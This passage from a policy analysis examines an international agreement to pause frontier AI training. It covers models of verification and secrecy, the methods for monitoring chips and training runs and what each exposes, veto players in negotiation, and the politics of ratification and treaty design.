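Beliefs about AI itself also matter. States that see a grave danger should be more willing to give up control and accept conditions that are hard to verify, while those that expect large benefits should care more about accuracy, because they would lose more from an unnecessary delay. The paper assumes that the signatories agree about both the danger and the benefits, and that they take the danger about as seriously as states took nuclear war in the 1960s.

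It recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the signatories would have to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The notice period is meant for cases where a country outside the treaty suddenly acquires enough chips to rival the leading signatories. Four months is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre has taken to construct so far, so the signatories would have time to respond. The paper would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

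Gan's scenario suggests a problem with using the same clause between signatories. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in 2.37 months if it broke out a year into the pause. Four months' notice would let the leader restart first. The follower would therefore do better to cheat than to withdraw openly, unless monitoring was likely to catch it quickly.

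By the end of the pause, the original gap may also be a poor guide to what each state wants, because the states may have acquired chips at different rates. The state that expects to move faster after a restart will have a reason to declare the conditions met, and its rival will have a reason to disagree. Each could present its position as a judgement about safety, and neither could easily show that it was sincere. The recommended terms favour the state that wants to restart, because it can reject the proposed conditions, refuse the two-year extension and wait for the treaty to expire.

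## What verification would reveal about each side, and what it would expose

In Gan's model, monitoring burdens both states for as long as the pause lasts. What the inspectors learn may be the harder problem. A rival that has counted the chips in a data centre also knows where the building is and how it gets its power, and may have an idea of what its owner is training.

### How inspection can prevent a deal

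Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states so rarely limit their arms, because a state could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections. There must be some reason that states find inspections unacceptable.

In their model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period, A either offers to settle its disputes with B or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in new weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Opening up raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict.

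Under a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it sees no sign of arming. Without inspections, B can be trusted to comply only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding arming or conflict, G is how much better off B would be once armed, and δ is the weight they give to the next period. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

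Suppose everything in dispute is worth 10 over time, δ is 0.9, λ and k are both 0.1, and G is 3. If A would tolerate B's arming without a deal, S is the expected cost of B's investments, which is 0.53 by the formulas in Coe and Vaynman's appendix. A then needs a 29% chance in each period of catching a failed attempt, or 50% if G is 4. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance the transparency requirement.

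If spies and satellites already give A a high enough chance of detecting a violation, the two states can sign without inspections. Otherwise B has to allow inspections, but they must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the agreement. Suppose A needs a 50% chance of detection, but any inspections that gave it more than 40% would also show it how to defeat B. No inspections would then satisfy both states, so there is no deal. If B could rearrange its sites so that inspections became dangerous only above a 70% chance of detection, any level from 50% to 70% would work.

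If inspections reveal only whether B is complying, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. B can allow more inspection until A is almost certain to notice a breach, and A can respond at least as well as it could have without an agreement. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how much else inspections reveal and whether A can be trusted not to use that information.

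The model also gives an innocent reason for secrecy. When there is no deal, B stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict. B isn't hiding its plans, since both states know that it will arm.

### The evidence from arms control

Besides Iraq, where Saddam Hussein feared for his regime's security, Coe and Vaynman examine the interwar period and the Cold War. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any large breach even without inspections. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because civilian factories could switch to military production.

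Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that intrusive inspection could work, but Britain would not accept it at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that officials feared inspection would make France stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack. Refusing inspection hid this weakness from enemies and also preserved France's mistaken confidence in the guarantee.

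The talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles come closer to a controlled comparison, because the two countries and the weapons stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed access to any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either.

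In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, negotiators settled on more limited inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides then signed a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the new inspections don't fully explain the agreement. But the episode suggests a government can overestimate what inspectors would expose, and so refuse a deal that would have been safe.

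Much of this evidence comes from officials' stated reasons, and an official who dislikes a treaty can cite secrecy as an excuse. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have such influence over treaties because the trade-off usually rules out inspections strong enough to satisfy them.

### What each method would tell a rival

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues divide verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that declared uses of AI chips match the owner's claims and obey the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

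The table compares the main methods. The technical studies are mostly about compliance, so the entries in the relative capability column are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | What it shows about compliance | What it shows about relative capability | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Whether declared chips are where they should be | How much computing power a side could use in a breakout | Locations and weak points of sites |
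| Classifying workloads | Whether chips are training a model or running an existing one | How a side divides its chips between development and use | Patterns of activity, and code if inspectors need it |
| Re-running declared training | Whether a run happened as described | How efficient a side's methods are, if details leak | Models, training data and algorithms |
| Evaluating models | Whether the submitted model stays within agreed limits | What that model can do, but not what others can do | The model itself and its weaknesses |
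| Hardware that enforces limits | That working devices block forbidden runs | Almost nothing | Control over a state's own chips |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Signs of hidden sites or false declarations | Possibly a great deal, including unreleased models | Anything the staff know |

Governments could start counting chips by hand immediately. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that prove their location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. This method may reveal only a chip's general area, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Exact locations would help a rival plan sabotage or an attack. But Baker's earlier study of nuclear treaties found that nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow even shared the locations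 of their weapon bases.

Inspectors could try to classify a data centre's work from its power use, but a government might disguise a training run. Temporary access to the code would make classification easier but expose more information. Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that, for example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry text answers but not the constant updates that a large training run needs, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

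Inspectors can check declared training by accounting for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm how the owner used 7 million of them, at most 200,000 were available for a forbidden run. They could confirm the declared work by re-running parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust, but this would require bringing in the model and data that the owner most wants to protect.

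An evaluation has to protect the model from the testers and establish that it is the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The testers could then confirm that the model they tested was also in public use, but not that it was the best one its owner had.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Both methods are more likely to work in a country where employees can safely speak to outsiders, so the same rules could reveal more about one side than the other.

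Protecting secrets may require better security than detecting violations does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a state would have to tamper with many chips to get around limits on training, while a thief might need to tamper with only one to extract a powerful model. A device could therefore be secure enough to verify a pause but still too risky for a developer to accept.

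Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expected that states could get around the chip-based methods until research and infrastructure had advanced considerably. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. A later survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also lists cryptographic proof of training among the methods that still need research and development.

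### Why counting compute does not measure capability

Two states can pass every inspection of their chips without either learning which is ahead in AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

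These limits would not hold capability constant. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, only four times the proposed limit, so better methods could bring a model of that quality under the limit. If one side's methods became twice as efficient every year and the other's didn't improve, after three years the first side would get eight times as much from a run at the limit. Inspectors would still find both sides equally compliant.

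For this reason, the proposed treaty also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The trade-off is especially severe here because an inspector has to understand an idea to judge whether the treaty forbids it, and can then take the idea home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores verification methods for such limits and warns that its own work could help people evade them.

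A follower can also gain capability through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can require much less computation than developing the same abilities independently. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) assert in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that DeepSeek almost certainly used the outputs of Western models, but they give no source.

A chip count would miss an undeclared model that a state trained before the agreement took effect and kept on a few storage drives. Developers can improve an existing model with further training, or get better answers from it by giving it more computing time. Scher and Thiergart expect that agreements may eventually have to cover both practices.

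A chip count therefore helps a leader estimate how fast a follower could move after a breakout, but not how far behind the follower is. Even with a perfect count, a leader that overestimated its lead could accept too little monitoring.

Equal chip counts could also create a new error, in which two states believe they are level when one has much better methods. In the race models, rivals that believe they are level tend to cut safety most, so this error would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed.

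Hiding the gap in capabilities can have advantages, though. If two states really are close, verifying compliance without measuring the gap could avoid giving them a new reason to hurry. Negotiators would have to decide whether verification should show who is ahead or only whether each side is complying.

### Checks that answer only yes or no

If a check revealed only whether a rival had kept the rules, most of the trade-off would disappear. The missile sensor came close to this. For a training run, a similar check might work as follows:

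1. The developer issues a cryptographic commitment to its model, data and code. This is a short string that fixes the contents of the files without revealing them.
2. Devices at the data centre record evidence of what the chips did.
3. A secure computer that both sides trust receives the files, re-runs randomly chosen parts of the training and compares the results with the record.
4. The computer releases only one answer, "match" or "no match".

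Researchers have worked on each step, but nobody has shown that the whole chain would withstand a determined government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still need to establish what the record meant. Baker and colleagues list how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an open problem. The same computation can also give slightly different results each time, so a re-run may not match exactly even if nobody cheated.

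Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could replace the trusted computer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that a committed model produced a particular output, or that each step of a training run used the committed data and weights. Another kind of proof shows that a finished model reaches a stated level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor. A state could use this to prove that it had a strong model without handing the model over, but it could not prove that it had no stronger one.

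These proofs require a lot of computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Their method checks only a sample of the computation, which cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds but makes a false claim more likely to pass any single check. They recommend it for cases with many repeated queries, or where cheats face penalties. If each check caught 5% of false claims, 50 independent checks would catch a persistent cheat 92% of the time, but a state that had to make only one false claim would be much more likely to escape detection.

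Even after proving that a declared run followed the rules, inspectors have to account for all the relevant chips, including any that the state has hidden, to show that no other run took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that would use such accounting to show that chips had not performed certain operations, but the design still needs research and development.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. Twenty can pick out one value from about a million. An inspector who could keep asking whether a training run had exceeded a new threshold would soon know its size, so the parties would need to fix the questions in advance.

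False alarms are another difficulty. If a check wrongly reported a breach 1% of the time and inspectors ran 200 checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 87%. The accused state might then have to open the files the check was meant to protect. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model. They expect a modest rate would not change its main results, but note that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain.

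A state might also refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal itself as a violation. The other side would then have clear grounds to respond, though it still wouldn't know whether the state was cheating or protecting something else.

### Reporting a breach or preventing one

When verification reveals a breach, the other government must decide how to respond. Hardware could instead block the forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a "guarantee processor", a secure chip that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and could either report what the AI chip had done or restrict what the AI chip could do.

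Enforcement would be most useful when the response window is short, because a leader might learn of a breakout too late for the report to help much. Chips that could not run the training would prevent the breakout. Enforcement could also require less disclosure, since a device can apply a rule without revealing what its owner is working on. But it would not restrict chips outside the system, and the two sides would still not know who was ahead.

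The main worry is that a hidden flaw in the processor could let the country that designed it shut down its rival's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes long-standing speculation that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. As a safeguard, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of a thousand tampered devices.

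Under some proposals, a large training run could start only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists. Designers would have to decide who held the keys and what happened if one party failed to reply, because otherwise a state might be able to block its rival's permitted work by staying silent. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make it harder for one state to abuse the system, but it could also delay the response to a real breach.

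### The case against trying

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject arms control for AI. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and they think applying it to a general-purpose technology is a category error. The same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in inventory. They also expect that China would cheat while American law held American companies to the agreement. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and expertise instead. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument and helped to generate its ideas.

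Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strongest against agreements on how states use AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail for these reasons. They think superintelligence is different, because developing it would require the largest data centres, which states could keep separate from the computers that run military AI. An inspector checking the size of a training run does not need to know whether the model will write legal briefs or phishing emails. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this argument becomes weaker if developers learn to train such systems on less hardware or across many small sites.

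The alternative that Dodge and Hochberg recommend also depends on tracking, because they want strict controls on chips, including those already sold, and on remote access to them. Governments that can track chips and remote access well enough to deny them to China should also be able to verify at least part of an agreement. But some of Dodge and Hochberg's own examples suggest that smuggling and rented computing power may defeat the tracking, which would make both the controls and verification less effective.

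The two sides emphasise different facts about past cheating. Dodge and Hochberg point to Soviet violations and to Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations, although earlier, weaker systems missed secret facilities. Both accounts can be true. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act, which better inspections would not have changed.

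Katzke and Futerman also argue that the danger of superintelligence is so great that states would accept a relatively high risk of exposing secrets to prevent it. Coe and Vaynman's model supports part of this argument. In the earlier example, doubling S, the amount the states save by avoiding a race, lowers the necessary chance of detection from 29% to 9%, so less intrusive inspections could be enough.

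But Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which increases the reward for cheating. If G rose from 3 to 5 at the same time, the necessary chance of detection would return to about 30%. A stolen model or training method would also be worth more to the inspecting state, which would make the security requirement harder to meet. A shared danger therefore justifies more exposure only if it raises both sides' losses from a race by more than it raises either side's gains from cheating or spying. The two governments would also have to agree that the danger was that great and expect the agreement to last, because neither could take back what the other's inspectors had learned.

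## How additional veto players change the prospects for agreement

Two governments that agreed on limits and inspections would still depend on others. American senators would have to approve a treaty, companies would have to open their data centres, and a third country might start training the models that the first two had given up. Any of these actors could ruin a deal, but some would narrow the bargaining range far more than others.

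### Tsebelis's theory, with numbers

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argues that how easily a country can change its policies depends on its win set, the set of policies that all its veto players prefer to the existing one. The win set tends to shrink when there are more veto players, when they want different things, and when each is more united internally.

Suppose several states are negotiating over how strict an AI agreement should be, on a scale where 0 means no agreement. Each state has an ideal point and prefers proposals closer to it. A state with an ideal point of 6 will accept anything between 0 and 12, because 12 is as far from 6 as 0 is. In general, a state with a positive ideal point i will accept anything between 0 and 2i.

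| Ideal points of the veto players | Strictness that all of them accept |
|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 0 to 12 |
| 10, 6 and 8 | 0 to 12 |
| 10, 6 and 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 10, 6 and −1 | nothing |

The state at 8 changes nothing because it accepts everything that the state at 6 accepts. The state at 2 removes two-thirds of the range of acceptable agreements. The state at −1 wants less restraint than exists today, perhaps because it wants other countries to lift their controls on chip exports, so it rejects every agreement. Adding one reluctant government could therefore end the talks, even though adding ten cautious ones might not narrow the range at all.

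Tsebelis adds that players should compare a proposal with what would happen without a decision, which may be worse than the present. If everyone expects a failed negotiation to set off a reckless race, the outcome without an agreement might be at −4 instead of 0. The state at −1 would then accept anything up to 2, because 2 and −4 are equally far from its ideal. A mild agreement becomes possible even though no state has changed its aims.

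Beliefs about the capability gap can also move the ideal points. A state that overestimates its lead may want limits of 2, but would want 6 if it knew its true lead. If the other state's ideal point is 10, correcting this mistake would triple the range, from 4 to 12. But a state that learned its lead was larger than it had thought might move the other way.

States can sometimes compensate a reluctant player for agreeing. Suppose that states at 10, 6 and 2 want an agreement with a strictness of 2 and a state at −1 does not. The agreement moves each of the first three two points closer to its ideal and moves the fourth two points further away. If all four value a point equally, the first three gain six points in total and can easily compensate the fourth for losing two, for example with chips or trade concessions. However, the reluctant state has a reason to exaggerate its loss, and each of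 the other three would prefer that the other two provide the compensation.

### More rivals to misjudge

In these examples the negotiators know every ideal point. Suppose instead that each party has an 80% chance of accepting a given proposal, independently of the others. Two parties will both accept 64% of the time, four will all accept 41% of the time, and ten will all accept 11% of the time.

Real decisions would not be independent. If four governments judged the danger of AI from the same evidence and always reached the same answer, the chance of agreement would stay at 80%. Joint research on the danger could make the parties' answers more alike, and so help a large negotiation more than a small one. The calculation also leaves out that negotiators can revise a proposal after a refusal.

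The number of capability gaps that states can misjudge grows faster than the number of states. Two states have one gap between them, four have six and ten have forty-five. Additional states also make a refusal harder to interpret. If China rejected a pause with the United States, American officials might infer that China expected to win, when it was worried about a third country that had not signed.

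### Evidence from civil wars

Cunningham (2006) applied the theory to civil wars in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, using monthly data he collected on all the parties to civil wars since the Second World War. He found that wars with more veto players last longer. Knowt's *Study Notes on Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, an unsigned student summary, report that he used logit regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome, and that 90 of the 288 conflicts had more than two actors.

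Cunningham gives several reasons for the result. With more veto players, fewer settlements satisfy everyone, and the parties know less about one another. Each has an incentive to hold out, since the last to sign can often get the best terms. Alliances also shift from one issue to the next, so the parties can't easily bargain as two blocs.

Cunningham (2011), in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide*, reports that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two. Adding one veto player can reduce the chance that a war ends at any given time by two-thirds. For example, a 3% chance each month would fall to 1%, and the war's expected length would rise from about three years to more than eight.

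Cunningham also compares Rwanda with Burundi. Rwanda's two combatants began talks early, learned from the fighting how much each would have to concede, and signed an agreement in 1993. In Burundi, years passed before negotiations began, and it took another decade for all the significant rebel groups to stop fighting. Having fewer parties made the Rwandan agreement easier to sign, but it did not stop extremists who opposed the agreement from beginning a genocide within a year.

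Other evidence is less consistent. *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars* (2012) presents a computer model in which groups of fighters split. Splits did not always prolong the simulated wars, and many ended in negotiated agreements. In real wars, causation may also run both ways, since a long war gives armed groups more time to break apart.

These findings support the theory in general but give no estimate for AI treaties. In the book chapter *Testing the effect of veto players on duration* (2012), Cunningham counts a group as a veto player only if it has separate aims, a cohesive organisation and the military strength to continue fighting alone. Most countries could not develop frontier AI alone, so they would not meet an equivalent test. States can also leave most of these countries out of an agreement and invite them to join later, whereas a peace settlement that omits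 a strong rebel army does not end the war.

### Who could block an AI agreement

An actor has a formal veto if a law or treaty gives it the right to refuse. An actor with a practical veto has no such right, but can defeat an agreement by continuing to race or by withholding something the parties need. Spoilers try to make the agreement fail, for example by leaking forged evidence of a breach, even if they could never build frontier AI.

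How many states have a practical veto depends on how long a pause lasts. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer reached the frontier. On these estimates, third countries could ruin a five-year pause but not a six-month one.

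In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Tsebelis's point about unity therefore applies to the opposition party. If the president's party has 53 seats and supports the treaty, the president needs 14 of the other 47 senators, and could win them if they decide individually but not if they vote against it as a bloc. In 2010, thirteen Republicans joined the Democrats to approve New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26.

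A president can avoid the Senate vote required for a treaty by making an agreement that is not formally a treaty. But Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) note in *The Ratification Premium* that even these agreements may need majorities in Congress to put them into effect. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law needed to inspect American companies until October 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A treaty that sent inspectors into private data centres would probably face a similar second round of bargaining.

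Congress does not always follow the White House on AI. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the White House had supported the moratorium. The vote concerned domestic regulation, so it is weak evidence of how the same senators would vote on a treaty with China.

The Senate has much less control over ending a treaty than over approving one. Presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote. Even if a pause needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, a president could later abandon it alone. Beijing could reasonably doubt that ratification made an American promise much more durable.

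China has fewer formal obstacles. The Standing Committee of its National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party leadership controls the committee. In Tsebelis's model, when one person or group decides alone, policy follows their preferences. China might therefore be able to sign an agreement quickly and change its policy just as quickly.

Chinese agencies could still make an agreement harder to carry out. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. An agency with these suspicions would probably object to American-designed devices for verifying a pause. The leadership could overrule it, so the agency has a veto only while the leadership defers to it. American negotiators might struggle to tell an agency's real objection from a bargaining tactic.

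If Washington offered China better access to chipmaking tools in return for a pause, the Dutch government could block part of the offer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China by refusing export licences. But it could not stop the United States or China from training models on chips they already had.

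Taiwan has a similar practical veto over the tracking of new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors would need its records. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would not accept it as an equal party to a treaty. One precedent for working around this is the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of nuclear sites in Taiwan, under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

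Including the European Union would add several formal vetoes. Its foreign policy decisions usually need unanimity among its 27 members, and some of its agreements with other countries also need ratification by each member. In October 2016, the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the signing of a trade agreement with Canada that every other government in the EU was ready to sign. A narrow treaty on frontier training might avoid this problem by leaving the EU out at first, but EU members could then host projects that the signatories had banned.

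A government that wanted to verify a pause would need help from AI companies, because they run the data centres and employ the people who understand them. The companies have no formal veto over a treaty, and governments can compel them to obey the law, but they also lobby. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill on the safety of large models, and the governor vetoed it, though that does not prove that the companies caused the veto.

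A company that opposes a limit on itself may accept one that also binds its rivals. Scher and colleagues report that xAI founder Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the AI race because he believed it would go ahead without him. Governments could misjudge company leaders as they misjudge foreign rivals, because a leader who fears falling behind and one who sees no danger may both oppose a national pause.

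### When opposition at home strengthens a negotiator

A veto at home can sometimes help a government get better terms. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator may gain from being unable to make concessions. In the earlier example, both states would accept a pause of six to eighteen months. If the state that wants the shorter pause has a legislature that will reject anything over nine months, and the rival knows this, that state's negotiator can hold out for six to nine months. But if the legislature's limit is five months, no deal is possible, because the rival will not accept less than six.

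Meunier and her co-authors find support for Schelling's argument in trade talks between the European Union and the United States. They argue that the EU often did well because its institutions limited what its negotiators could concede. Hard bargaining is more dangerous over an AI pause, because failed trade talks usually leave both sides trading on the old terms, while failed talks over a pause might leave them in a faster race.

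Citing a stubborn legislature to win concessions also depends on the rival believing the claim. A negotiator whose legislature is flexible has an incentive to describe it as stubborn, for the same reason that states in Fearon's model exaggerate their strength. American opposition may be easier to prove than Chinese opposition because senators state their views in public. If Beijing wrongly dismissed a senator's threat as a bluff, it could ask for terms that the president could not deliver.

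*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with foreign governments and with the people at home who must approve the result. A government with a large win set, meaning that its domestic approvers would accept a wide range of deals, is more likely to reach an agreement, but its rivals can also push it towards worse terms. Putnam distinguished deliberately breaking a promise from failing to get it approved, which he called involuntary defection. A rival that mistakes involuntary defection for a deliberate breach may conclude that its partner was never sincere and refuse to negotiate again.

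Foreign demands can also help one side of an argument at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, while the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam found that some officials in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and the international bargain helped them prevail. A reciprocal Chinese promise could similarly help officials who want stricter AI safety rules, but their opponents could use a Chinese demand to portray the rules as a foreign plot.

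### What ratification costs hawks and doves

Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can make agreements with a rival, as a hawk can, but has to offer more in return for support at home. They call this extra amount a ratification premium. Their argument differs from the common view that only a hawk such as Richard Nixon could have opened relations with communist China, since nobody would suspect him of weakness.

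In their model, the president and a few specialists in Congress know whether the rival will keep an arms treaty. The senator whose vote decides the outcome does not. Each actor values a share m of national resources spent on the military, when the rival spends n, at

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n)

The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is the benefit of being stronger than the rival. Hawks have a higher g because they care more about this benefit.

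Suppose both countries spend 25% of their resources on the military. In this formula, an actor with a g of 1 is content with that level, but a dove with a g of 0.64 would like to spend only 15%, even if the rival makes no cuts. The dove might therefore sign a treaty that it knew the rival would break. Senators who understand this can't treat the president's signature as proof that the treaty is safe.

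The president can ask a hawkish specialist to endorse the treaty. If the specialist is hawkish enough, the endorsement is still credible even when everyone knows the president offered something in return. The president usually offers more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear agreements. Nixon easily won approval for the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements. Jimmy Carter nearly won approval for the second by offering higher defence spending, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, and the concessions needed for approval became too great. George W. Bush easily won approval for a treaty with Russia in 2003, while Barack Obama had to promise a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to win approval for New START. Kennedy had also made promises to sceptics to win Senate consent to the 1963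 test ban.

Four cases can illustrate the theory but not establish how large the premium usually is. Party politics may also explain part of the premium, since senators gain from defeating a president of the other party. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot always separate this motive from hawkish beliefs.

A president who wanted to slow AI for domestic reasons would face the same suspicion as a dove on nuclear weapons. Senators might think the president would accept a pause even if China planned to cheat. The president would then need support from specialists whom senators trusted to judge Chinese compliance and the size of the American lead. Those specialists could demand more money for military AI or new data centres in return.

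Such payments could damage the pause. If both sides won domestic support with more computing power, the response window would shrink, as it does in Gan's scenario. China might also see the spending as preparation to break the pause. Money for chip tracking or cyber defence would probably be less alarming.

### Outsiders as verifiers and mediators

A country can join an agreement without gaining a veto over it. For example, a third country could host the trusted computers that check each side's training records, or supply inspectors who report only whether each side is complying.

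The rivals would need to be able to replace any country that helps with verification. A country with the only trusted data centre could halt verification by closing the centre, which would give it a practical veto. Having two or three hosts in different countries would reduce this power, but the rivals would have to protect their models and data in more places.

A mediator could privately ask each government for the shortest and longest pause it would accept, then tell them only whether the ranges overlapped. Neither government would learn the other's exact limits, but each might still expect to get better terms by claiming a range narrower than it would really accept.

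Outside help has a mixed record when many parties can block a settlement. Doyle and Sambanis studied 27 peacebuilding efforts led by the United Nations after civil wars and counted 13 successes. Ten of the 16 efforts in wars with two parties succeeded, compared with three of the 11 in wars with more. These numbers are too small to rule out chance, and the wars with more parties may have been harder for other reasons.

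Additional signatories can also make ratification easier. Ward, Hugh-Jones and Milewicz (2018), in *Signaling By Signature*, find that countries are more likely to ratify a treaty when its signatories include well-informed countries. Legislators may take such a signature as evidence that the treaty is sound. The signature of a country with its own AI testing institute might reassure senators who doubted the president's claims, provided they believed that country had judged the treaty independently.

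### Few decision-makers or many

Treaty designers can invite many countries to join without giving each one control over later changes. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council can admit other powerful states, but the draft requires only a few parties to agree to change the terms. The coalition also tries to recruit as many countries as possible.

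The main argument for this design is speed. As algorithms improve, the parties may need to tighten a limit on computing power sooner than a large conference could agree to do so. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once the two leading powers do, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. They propose sanctioning countries that refuse and, if necessary, disrupting dangerous projects outside the agreement.

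They give no direct evidence that these incentives would work. Without a formal veto, a smaller country that joined would be accepting whatever limits Washington and Beijing later chose, as well as those in the original text. If it thought the two would use the agreement to preserve their lead, it might stay out and build its own systems, which could act as a veto in practice.

*Article XIV*, the amendment clause of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a majority of the Executive Council change specific definitions and methods, which would probably include some technical limits. Changes to the treaty's basic purposes or voting rules need an amendment. At least a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it.

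Unanimity protects small countries from terms they never agreed to, but it makes amendments hard to pass. If each party independently has a 98% chance of accepting an amendment, two parties will both accept it 96% of the time, fifty will all accept it 36% of the time, and a hundred 13%. *Article XIV* offers a faster route for amendments that the council recommends, which pass unless a party objects within 90 days. Every country can still veto these amendments, but none can block one by failing to reply.

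The choice of voting rule would also affect who could join the council. If the United States and China were its only members, a majority would require both of them. Once a third country joined, any two members could outvote the other. Each power would therefore have reason to oppose a new member that usually voted with its rival. Requiring both powers to approve any decision would solve this problem, but it would also let either power block action on its own breach.

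### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, shows what negotiators may give up for wider consent. The 46 member states of the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel.

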